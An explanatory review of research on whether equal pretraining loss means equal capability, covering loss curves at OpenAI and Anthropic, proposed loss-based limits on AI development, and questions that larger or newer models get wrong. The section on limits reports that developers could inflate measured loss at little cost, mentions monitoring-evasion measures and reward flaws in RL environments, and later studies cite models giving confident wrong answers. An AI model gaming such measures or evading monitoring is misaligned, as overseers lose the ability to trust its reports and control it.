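Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, because loss is an average over tokens. Suppose a held-out text has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them state facts, such as the name of a capital city. One change to a model lowers its loss by 0.5 on each of the ten factual tokens and doesn't affect the rest. Another change lowers the loss by about 0.005 on each of the other 990 tokens. Both lower the average loss by about 0.005, but only the first makes the correct facts more probable, by 65% each. The two resulting models could easily score differently on a quiz about those ten facts.

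Equal loss implies equal ability only if models with the same loss have learned roughly the same things. That depends on how else the models differ.

### Models trained on the same data

The claim holds up best when the models have read the same text. In *LLMs on the Line*, a paper from 2025, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues studied how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another text or on a downstream task. For models trained on one dataset, the relation followed a shifted power law:

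L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

E_text and E_task are the levels that the two losses approach as models improve, and K and κ set the shape of the curve between them. The researchers varied parts of the training recipe to see which changed the curve. The pretraining data did, but model size, optimizer settings and the tokenizer had little effect. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with the earlier ones, generally made little difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to choose data for downstream performance and the network design for efficiency.

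Experiments by Du and colleagues fit this result. Models of three sizes, trained on the same data, all began to beat chance on MMLU at about the same loss.

However, the power law only relates one loss to another, so benchmark accuracy can still vary when the law fits closely. Zhao and colleagues' partly retrained models had nearly the same training loss, but their MMLU scores fell into separate groups.

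Liu, Xie and colleagues had already found exceptions in 2022, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models on simplified datasets, including text generated from artificial grammars. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and check that a model had reached it. They produced different models with this same minimal loss by continuing training after the loss had stopped falling, using larger networks, or changing the training algorithm.

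Researchers have used linear probes to compare language models with equal pretraining loss. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network itself stays unchanged, so its accuracy depends on how useful those activations are for the task. They found that probe accuracy could differ between these models.

An extreme case makes the result less surprising. In principle, a network could reach the lowest possible loss by storing the right next-token probabilities for every possible context in a lookup table, but its internal activations would contain little that a classifier for a new task could use. Another network could compute the same probabilities by analyzing the grammar of the text.

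Liu and colleagues linked the differences to the flatness of the solution that training finds. If small random changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, the solution is flat. Near a minimum, adding independent random changes with variance σ² to every parameter raises the loss by about

(σ²/2) × tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Among models with the same minimal loss, flatter ones did better on downstream tasks. Liu and colleagues also proved that the random noise from training on small batches pushes a model toward flatter solutions. This explains how a model can keep improving after its loss has stopped changing.

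The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models whose loss was still falling, and most of what a model learns at that stage also lowers its loss. Liu and colleagues compared models that had reached the minimum, where further improvement could not lower the loss. Developers of large language models normally stop training well before that point. For models trained on the same data, equal loss is therefore a good guide to equal ability, though not an exact one. The exceptions that Liu and colleagues found come from simplified datasets, so they are of little use for estimating how large the gaps in ability might be in practice.

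### Models trained on different data

The constants in the power law change with the training data. Suppose two datasets both give K = 1, κ = 1 and E_text = 1.8, but E_task is 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. If a model trained on each dataset reaches a loss of 2.2 on ordinary web text, the loss on the correct answers to a test would be 0.8 with the first dataset and 1.0 with the second. On the MMLU curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, those losses correspond to accuracies of 48% and 36%. The two models would have the same loss on web text but differ by 12 percentage points on the test, because one dataset contained more of what the test covers.

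The choice of held-out text matters for the same reason, as the comparison of C4 and RedPajama showed. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the development of that model, quotes OpenAI staff who say this code is still the best held-out text they have, and that the models can't have memorized it from the web because it isn't public.

Raising the share of code in the training mix would probably lower the loss on code, so the newer model would look stronger on OpenAI's chart even if it were no better at history or medicine. Raschka thinks that decisions such as how much code to include may account for some of the gains from pretraining at large AI companies. Raschka would also like to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help separate the effect of scale from that of better training recipes.

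The philosopher Toby Ord raised the same objection to OpenAI's chart. Newer models have trained with more emphasis on code, he argued, so their loss on code may exaggerate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) tested how much this matters for models with public weights. He measured their loss on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous text, all published after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three groups correlated strongly, and his main result stayed about the same whichever group he used.

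This supports using code as a rough gauge, but it doesn't settle the question for OpenAI's curve. Ivanov's models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and across such a wide range, stronger models tend to have a lower loss on every kind of text. This produces a high correlation even if extra code gives some models an advantage. A comparison of two models with nearly equal losses is much more sensitive to the training mix. Ivanov also found that losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly as losses on the groups.

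### Models with different post-training

The claim fails most clearly when post-training differs, because the pretraining loss describes only the base model.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 on December 4, 2026, in reply to Pachocki. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures. The capability scores are on AECI, Anthropic's internal index, not Epoch AI's ECI.

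| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. A comparison with GPT-4.5, a much larger model without o3's training in reasoning, suggests that loss could explain little of the capability gap. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher. At that rate, a 0.002 difference in loss would correspond to less than one point. This estimate is crude because GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o also differ in their post-training, but even a rate ten times higher would account for only about a third of the gap.

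Loss also ranks two of the models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06 on its own ECI. These scores are close to the figures on Anthropic's index, so the choice of index makes little difference here.

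Post-training can make a model much better at solving problems without changing the loss of its base model. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with a probability of 0.90. If errors are independent, it solves the problem 35% of the time. If reinforcement learning then taught the model to check its work and correct half of its errors, the probability for each step would rise to 0.95, and it would solve the problem 60% of the time. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges this limit of loss as a measure of ability, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

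Ivanov estimated how much models improve at a fixed loss. He collected 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear equation to their scores on Epoch AI's index:

ECI = a + b × L + c × t

L is the loss of the base model, adjusted so that tokenizers don't affect it, and t is the release date of the finished model in years. The constant c is therefore the yearly improvement in score among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores.

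The best open-weight models of the period gained 13.3 points a year. The equation's gain of 6.9 points a year at equal loss is 52% of that, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If two models have equal loss but one came out 18 months later, the equation predicts that the later one will score about 10 points higher.

The 52% only approximates the share of progress that comes from post-training, because the release date stands in for everything that changed over time and did not show up in the loss. This includes better post-training, longer reasoning and training data better suited to the benchmarks. The ratio also compares different groups of models, since 6.9 is an average over all 19 models and 13.3 is the trend of the best ones. Ivanov left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on the available hardware. Restricting the analysis to a single developer's models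 changed the estimate more than other variations did, but 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

Loss is still highly informative about ability in this regression. If loss were unrelated to ability, the models' scores would rise only with time. Loss and later training each appear to account for a large part of the progress in open-weight models, and neither appears to be a good substitute for the other.

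### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's curve is the longest public record of loss at a leading AI company, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the current evaluation text, GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and later models went below 0.8. According to Overfeed.news, OpenAI said that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

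Cotra and Denain, writing with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these points, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of about four to ten for the factor of seven, depending on how it fits the trend. The line for the slow period, 2022 to 2025, also averages an early drop and a long flat stretch. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's almost three years later, and that the rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3.

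Under the Hoffmann formula, if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by less each year, so steady growth in compute would not produce such a break. A sudden acceleration requires faster growth in compute, or a better training recipe or better data.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, close to the date of METR's break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research, and then used computing capacity it already had for a series of larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that a very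 large training run takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the leading explanation.

If gw is right, the fast decline is partly temporary. A company can apply a backlog of research only once, and after that its loss should fall more slowly unless something else has changed.

The measurement may also exaggerate the break. Ord suspects that the curve's shape could be an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. A change in the share of code in the training mix could also steepen the curve. But having little held-out text would mostly add random error, and it is hard to see why random error would make one model after another look better.

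机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes Anthropic's loss curve, which offers an independent check and runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to Techkoll, METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

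This supports gw's explanation, catching up, for part of the break, because Anthropic had no long stall and its acceleration is less obvious. It also counts against catching up as the whole explanation, since Anthropic's loss seems to have started falling faster too.

The steepness of the two curves is hard to compare because each company measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage, only the slopes can be compared, not the values. Even the slopes require caution, because if one codebase is harder to predict, the same improvement in a model may lower its loss by 0.10 on that code and by 0.05 on the other. It is safer to compare whether and when each company's curve bends.

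### Loss and capability accelerated at different times

If loss determined ability, a sharp break in loss should produce a break in capability scores at about the same time. According to Techkoll, METR found no such break in either the ECI or the METR Capability Index.

Capability accelerated in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the scores by developer and attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, and doubts the popular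 view that help from AI coding agents caused the later speed-up.

The capability of OpenAI's models therefore rose quickly during one period while loss changed little. In the next period, loss fell quickly, but the trend in capability did not visibly change. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarizes. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly improved. OpenAI's progress may have shifted between this skill and the quality of the base model, so that overall capability rose more steadily than either one.

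In a made-up example, better use of tokens adds 12 points to the index one year and better pretraining adds 2, for a rise of 14. The next year they add 4 and 10, so the index rises by 14 again, even though pretraining contributed five times as much as before. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and describes its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. The hypothesis would gain support if researchers could measure how well each model uses extra tokens and found that this ability improved more slowly in 2026.

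机器之心 reports that Anthropic's newest model, an internal one from November 2026, had a much lower loss than its predecessors and also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. One model can't show how much of the higher score came from pretraining.

### Loss as a basis for limits

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan summarizes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone. The aim is to keep AI from advancing faster than people's ability to oversee it.

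Loss is useful for this purpose because developers already measure it and, as Lorica also notes, it still measures progress after a benchmark has become too easy. It is available before post-training, so a developer could stop before turning a base model into a more capable system. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and accepts that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

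A limit on loss also captures progress that a limit on training compute would miss. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus argues that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish provided evidence for this when he disclosed, according to 机器之心, that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, often far less. A limit on loss could have affected those models even though a compute limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs would not have.

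Kaplan sees three drawbacks to a limit on loss, the most direct being that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's example, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had a loss of 0.902, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped only GPT-4.5.

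Developers could also make their loss look worse without weakening their models. Kaplan thinks changing how a company trains or the format of the evaluation would do this and cost almost nothing. One simple method is to flatten the probabilities. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, taking the square root of both and rescaling them gives 0.75 and 0.25. The loss on that token rises from 0.105 to 0.288, but the correct token is still the most likely one, so a program that always picks the most likely token would write the same text. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text zero probability, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

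An outside auditor with access to the model could detect and undo the flattening. Changes made during training would be harder to find. This drawback is therefore most serious if developers report their own losses and nobody checks them.

Kaplan also worries that a limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. A flaw in one of the artificial environments used to train a model can reward the wrong behavior. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore slow the part of training that the limit's designers can measure while speeding up reinforcement learning, which worries Kaplan more.

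Ivanov estimates from a regression that if a limit stopped loss from falling and everything else continued as before, open-weight models would still gain 6.9 ECI points a year instead of 13.3. He concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, with a range of 35% to 75% of the current speed remaining. He considers this potentially worthwhile, but isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models. If developers moved money and staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, the slowdown would be smaller.

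Another objection is that it is hard to know where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by observing that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the forecast does not identify them. If a government or company wanted to stop just before models could carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, it would need to know the loss at which that ability appears. Developers can learn this threshold from past models only after one has crossed it, and a change in data or post-training can move it.

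This objection is strongest against a limit meant to block a specific ability. Pachocki's proposal ties each limit to progress in monitoring, so a developer could also use the limits as regular checkpoints, for example by pausing after every fall of 0.05 until its monitoring had caught up. The developer would still have to guess how large each step should be. At METR's estimate of 0.156 a year, a fall of 0.05 takes about four months, and nobody can predict whether models will improve slightly or gain a dangerous new skill in that time.

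Such a system could work without companies comparing their losses directly, because each could set limits on its own curve. Don't Worry About the Vase accepts this as a starting point and argues that how loss changes across one company's models matters most at first. Making the limits equally strict would be harder, because a 0.05 fall in loss on OpenAI's code may represent more or less progress than the same fall on Anthropic's.

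Kaplan proposes keeping loss as a measure and adding a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additional measures address the dangers more directly than loss does, and they would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But developers can take most of them only after training the model, and capability scores depend on which tests evaluators use and how they run them. Loss gives an earlier but less specific warning, so it is better used alongside the other measures than alone.

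## Questions on which larger models do worse

A larger model can do worse on some questions even on a benchmark whose average score rises steadily with model size. Comparing one large model with one small one isn't enough to determine how common such losses are, because changing the training seed alone changes many answers. In the BERT comparison by Zhong and colleagues, the smaller model was right and the larger one wrong on 4.5% of the questions. With two copies of the same model trained from different seeds, each would be right where the other was wrong on about 4%, so the larger model's apparent losses were hardly more common than the seed alone would produce.

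### Fifty models of each size

Zhong and colleagues therefore used 50 models of each size, which came from ten pretraining runs, each fine-tuned (trained further on labeled examples) five times. They did this for five sizes of BERT, from MINI with 4 layers to LARGE with 24, and for three tasks. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, QQP tests whether two questions mean the same thing, and SST-2 tests whether a film review is positive or negative.

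Instance accuracy is the success rate of one model size on one question. If 35 of the 50 BERT-LARGE models get a question right, the estimated instance accuracy of BERT-LARGE on that question is 0.70. A decaying instance is a question on which the true instance accuracy is lower for the larger of two model sizes.

On MNLI, the overall accuracy of the 50 models of one size had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Yet models with different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 7% to 9% of the questions, and models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 10% to 11%. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with two models that both score 60% but agree on only 20% of their predictions. This is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, because both models must be right on at least 20% of the questions.

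### Separating real losses from luck

Even with 50 models per size, the larger size will have a lower measured success rate on some questions by chance. To estimate how many, Zhong and colleagues split the ten pretraining runs of each size in half and compared two mixed groups, each with five small and five large runs. Both groups have the same mix of sizes, so any difference between their success rates on a question is noise.

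This leads to a lower bound on the share of decaying instances. Let D(t) be the share of questions on which the large models' measured success rate is at least t below the small models' rate, and let D′(t) be the share on which one mixed group is at least t below the other. Then, on average over seeds,

share of decaying instances ≥ D(t) − D′(t)

This is because, if the larger size is truly at least as good on a question, a measured drop of t is no more likely between the two sizes than between the two mixed groups. On such questions, subtracting D′ therefore removes, on average, at least all the false alarms. Only decaying instances can make the difference positive, and each counts at most once.

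The table compares MINI with LARGE on MNLI.

| Measured drop in success rate | Small against large models, D | Mixed groups, D′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| 0.9 or more | 0.91% | about 0 | 0.91% |
| 1.0 | 0.48% | about 0 | 0.48% |

The largest difference gives the best lower bound. By this measure, the larger models are worse on at least about 4% of the questions, although their average accuracy is about 10 points higher. Choosing the threshold after seeing the data inflates the bound by about a tenth. The true share could be well above 4%, because the method cannot distinguish small declines from noise.

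The proof requires independent runs, but models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run are not independent. Suppose one pretraining run in ten makes a small model always right on a question and the other nine make it always wrong, while every large model is right 20% of the time. Large models are then better on average, with an accuracy of 0.2 against 0.1. With two pretraining runs per size, however, there is a 1% chance that both small runs produce models that are always right, and measured accuracy then drops by 0.8 from the small size to the large. The mixed groups can never differ by that much, so comparing them would not show that the drop is a false alarm.

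Zhong and colleagues therefore merged the five fine-tuned versions of each pretraining run into one prediction, which left ten independent predictions for each model size. The 4% comes from this stricter analysis. Treating all 50 models as independent gives 6%.

For all three tasks, the table shows the bounds under the looser assumption.

| Task | Accuracy, MINI | Accuracy, LARGE | Questions that improve, at least | Questions that decay, at least |
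|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 74.3% | 83.8% | 21.4% | 5.9% |
| QQP | 87.3% | 91.0% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 94.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% |

The gain in accuracy does not equal the difference between the last two columns, because the success rate on many questions changes only partly, for example from 0.5 to 0.7. Decaying questions are rarer on the tasks with higher scores, but so are improving ones. MNLI has about one decaying question for every 3.6 that improve, and SST-2 has about one for every 2.9.

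The method also needs fewer models than a standard significance test on each question. With two pretraining runs per size, it found that LARGE was less accurate than MINI on at least 1.9% of MNLI questions, while the standard test found no such questions.

### Wrong labels, continuing gains and sources of noise

A question whose accepted answer is wrong can look like a decaying question, because a model that learns the right answer is marked incorrect. To test this, one of the researchers reread a mix of ordinary questions and questions on which the success rate had dropped by at least 0.9, without knowing which were which. On MNLI, 66% of the decaying questions had clearly correct labels, compared with 86% of the others. Of the decaying questions, 17% had debatable but reasonable labels and 9% had wrong ones. The pattern was similar on the other two tasks, and a second researcher reached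 the same conclusion.

Wrong and disputed labels therefore explain only some of the decay. If accuracy drops by at least 0.9 on 0.91% of MNLI questions, and two thirds of those questions have correct labels, then BERT-MINI is almost always right and BERT-LARGE almost always wrong on correctly labeled questions that make up roughly 0.6% of the test. Zhong and colleagues looked for a pattern in these questions and found none.

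Among questions with similar success rates at the MEDIUM model size, those whose success rates had risen more from MINI to MEDIUM also tended to improve more from MEDIUM to LARGE. On MNLI, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.33. When questions were not grouped by their success rate at MEDIUM, the correlation was zero, because a success rate that has already risen from 0 to 1 cannot rise further. Past gains on a question predict later gains only weakly, since even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in later gains.

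Zhong and colleagues also split the average error rate into three parts:

error = (1 − a)² + V_pretraining + V_fine-tuning

Here a is the instance accuracy, so the first part measures how wrong the models are as a group. The second and third parts are the variances due to the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. On MNLI, the three parts were 0.203, 0.017 and 0.036 for MINI, and 0.111, 0.007 and 0.043 for LARGE. The larger models were more accurate and depended less on the pretraining seed, but more on the fine-tuning seed. Across tasks, fine-tuning caused two to eight times as much variance as pretraining. Repeating only fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining, would therefore average out most of the noise.

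These results are strong evidence that average improvement can hide real losses on individual questions, but the models are small by current standards (the original BERT-LARGE has 340 million parameters). They were also trained for one task, in which they only chose among a few labels, so the 4% is not an estimate for today's generative models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides fifty pretraining runs of small generative models and measures how well their answers to individual questions agree across seeds, so a similar test is possible for those models. Ten pretraining runs at the largest sizes would be far too expensive.

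### Easy questions and confident errors

Generative models, unlike BERT classifiers, can give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied how this changes with model size and post-training. They tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family up to GPT-4, ten of Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Seventeen were base models and fifteen had some post-training.

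The five tests covered addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science questions, and practical text tasks such as finding the domain in an email address. Each question came in 15 natural wordings. The models always output their most likely next token, and a program sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, evasions and other text that did not answer the question. Difficulty scores, based on a survey, ranged from 0 to 100 and gave the percentage of people expected to fail. For example, adding 24427 and 7120 scored 35.

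Accuracy rose with size and post-training, and it fell as questions became harder for people. But the models still made errors on easy questions. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions, after correcting the science scores for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

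Zhou and colleagues thus found more stagnation than decline on easy questions. They also averaged their results over groups of questions of similar difficulty, so the results do not show how often a larger model failed a question that a smaller one answered correctly.

Wrong answers did become more common. In an invented example, a base model gives 30 correct, 50 avoidant and 20 incorrect responses to 100 questions, and its post-trained version gives 50, 5 and 45. Accuracy rises by 20 points, but wrong answers more than double. Among the responses that are not correct, the share that are wrong rather than avoidant rises from 29% to 90%. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of shift in all three families, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Among base models, the share of incorrect responses also grew with training compute.

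How much the drop in avoidance counts as lower reliability depends on what the avoidant responses were. Base models mostly "avoided" questions by producing text that was not an answer, which is different from recognizing questions they could not answer. Post-trained models more often responded that they could not answer, which is an improvement, but not often enough to offset the overall drop in avoidance. In most cases, they also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

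In a second survey, participants judged whether model responses were correct, and they did not reliably catch the errors. The only questions on which they seldom accepted a wrong answer were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Post-training made the models less sensitive to wording, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused part of the problem by rewarding high benchmark scores and penalizing hesitant answers. They acknowledge that most participants were not experts and that they left out models with tools or advanced reasoning. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, outside researchers mentioned the absence of GPT-4o and o1, and one of them, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, called the study interesting and well executed. In a supplementary document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of similar failures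 by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models. These examples show that such errors still occurred, but not how often, because they were hand-picked.

Later measurements are more favorable to newer models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from simple tests and found that more capable models were more reliable, though almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every test. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), newer models were more consistent over repeated attempts at tasks they could solve, on every benchmark tested except HealthBench, a medical one. On three benchmarks, which covered hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks, these gains were larger on the harder tasks. This resembles the pattern that Zhou and colleagues saw in GPT-4.

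The amount of computation a model uses when answering, like its size and training, can change which questions it gets right. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares the performance of reasoning models with the error rates of people who took a nationwide exam. With more computation, the models correctly answered some of the hardest questions they had otherwise missed, but overthinking made some results worse.

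### Questions lost between model versions

When developers replace a model with a new version, they face the same question about individual answers. A negative flip is a question that the old version answers correctly and the new one answers incorrectly. The negative flip rate is

NFR = (questions that only the old version gets right) / (all questions that the old version gets right)

Researchers first used the measure for image classifiers and then for language models. They have also applied it to other changes, such as training a model on human preferences. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies it to teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions.

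*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports negative flip rates for five updates of public models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives these rates. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MBPP is a set of basic programming problems.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
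|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K | 2.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| MATH | 5.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
| HumanEval | 12.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

Average scores rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama's MMLU-Pro score, which fell by 0.6 points. With Qwen 3, the MMLU-Pro score rose by 2.1 points even though the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that its predecessor had answered correctly. Those 365 questions are 12% of the test, so the new model must have correctly answered about 14% of the test that its predecessor had missed.

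The old and new versions were similar in size, so these flips come from differences other than scale, including the data, the post-training and the random seed.

### Losses near the ceiling

The share of questions a new model can lose shrinks as its score approaches 100%, because every lost question is one of its errors. A model that scores 94% can have lost at most 6% of the test. On GSM8K, the flip rate was lower for updates that reached higher scores: 23.6% at about 55%, 8.1% at 84%, 4.9% at 85%, 4.2% at 91% and 2.6% at 94%.

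A model with a nearly perfect score makes few errors, but a large share of them can be on questions its predecessor had solved. Qwen 3 made only about 80 errors on GSM8K, and its predecessor had solved 31 of those questions, more than a third. On MMLU-Pro, the share was about a fifth. The share was higher on GSM8K than on MMLU-Pro in all five updates.

### Repeated answers to the same question

Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each version, always choosing the most likely token. This makes the result reproducible, but luck can still affect which answer is chosen. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny change in training can reverse their order.

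Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, instead drew ten random answers per question from each version. The test used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, and two of the same updates, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3. Cacioli borrowed an index from clinical psychology that divides the change in success rate by an estimate of its measurement error:

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

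A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. By this standard, Llama 3.1 improved on 11.0% of the questions and got worse on 10.3%, with a net accuracy gain of 1.6 points. Qwen 3 improved on 15.3% and got worse on 12.7%, with a net gain of 2.8 points.

The standard is too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. Cacioli applied the same estimate of measurement error to all questions. That estimate was small because most questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, so a change of two answers in ten was enough to meet the standard. If a question's true success rate is 0.5 in both versions, two samples of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time.

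Many of the changes were far too large for this explanation. The median size of a reliable change was 0.50 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen. If both versions had a true success rate of 0.5, they would differ by nine answers in ten on only about one question in 25,000. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance could produce. The number of Llama losses exceeded that range, but the number of Qwen losses fell within it. The evidence that individual answers changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact number of losses.

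Counting flips from single answers would have given a different list of changed questions. For Llama, comparing each version's single most likely answer missed 42% of the questions that Cacioli's index classified as changed, and 25% of the questions the comparison flagged showed no reliable change.

### Why a model loses a question

A larger model may get a question wrong that a smaller model got right because of chance, a wrong label, changed behavior after post-training, or a real loss of ability, and each of these causes produces different evidence.

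Chance affects both a model's training and its answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) separates the two effects for models that learn from problems with checkable answers. With 32 answers per problem, two evaluations of the same model produced lists of problems at a given difficulty that overlapped by 0.798, where 1 means identical lists. Lists from models with different training seeds overlapped by 0.751. The disagreement was therefore 0.202 for the same model and 0.249 for different seeds, so sampling answers could account for about 81% of the apparent effect of the training seed. With 128 answers per problem, the share was still about 74%.

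Sampling more answers per question reduces the sampling noise, but measuring the effect of the training seed requires repeating the training with different seeds. Zhong and colleagues did this, while the studies of version updates compared one released model with another. Even a drop in a question's success rate from 1.0 to 0.1 between versions might not have occurred if the developer had trained the new version with a different seed.

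Wrong labels matter most when models score close to 100%. If 2% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores 98%, and a weaker model that happens to make the same mistakes as the answer key beats it on the faulty questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* attributes most of the errors on most nearly solved benchmarks to wrong labels or bad questions. On such benchmarks, the questions on which a larger model does worse are weak evidence about its ability until someone has checked them.

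Wrong labels explain less of the decline on harder tests such as MMLU-Pro. As models improve, those in every family should tend to do worse on a mislabeled question. But Cacioli found a correlation of only 0.11 between Llama's changes and Qwen's on the questions that could be compared, so the two families mostly got worse on different questions.

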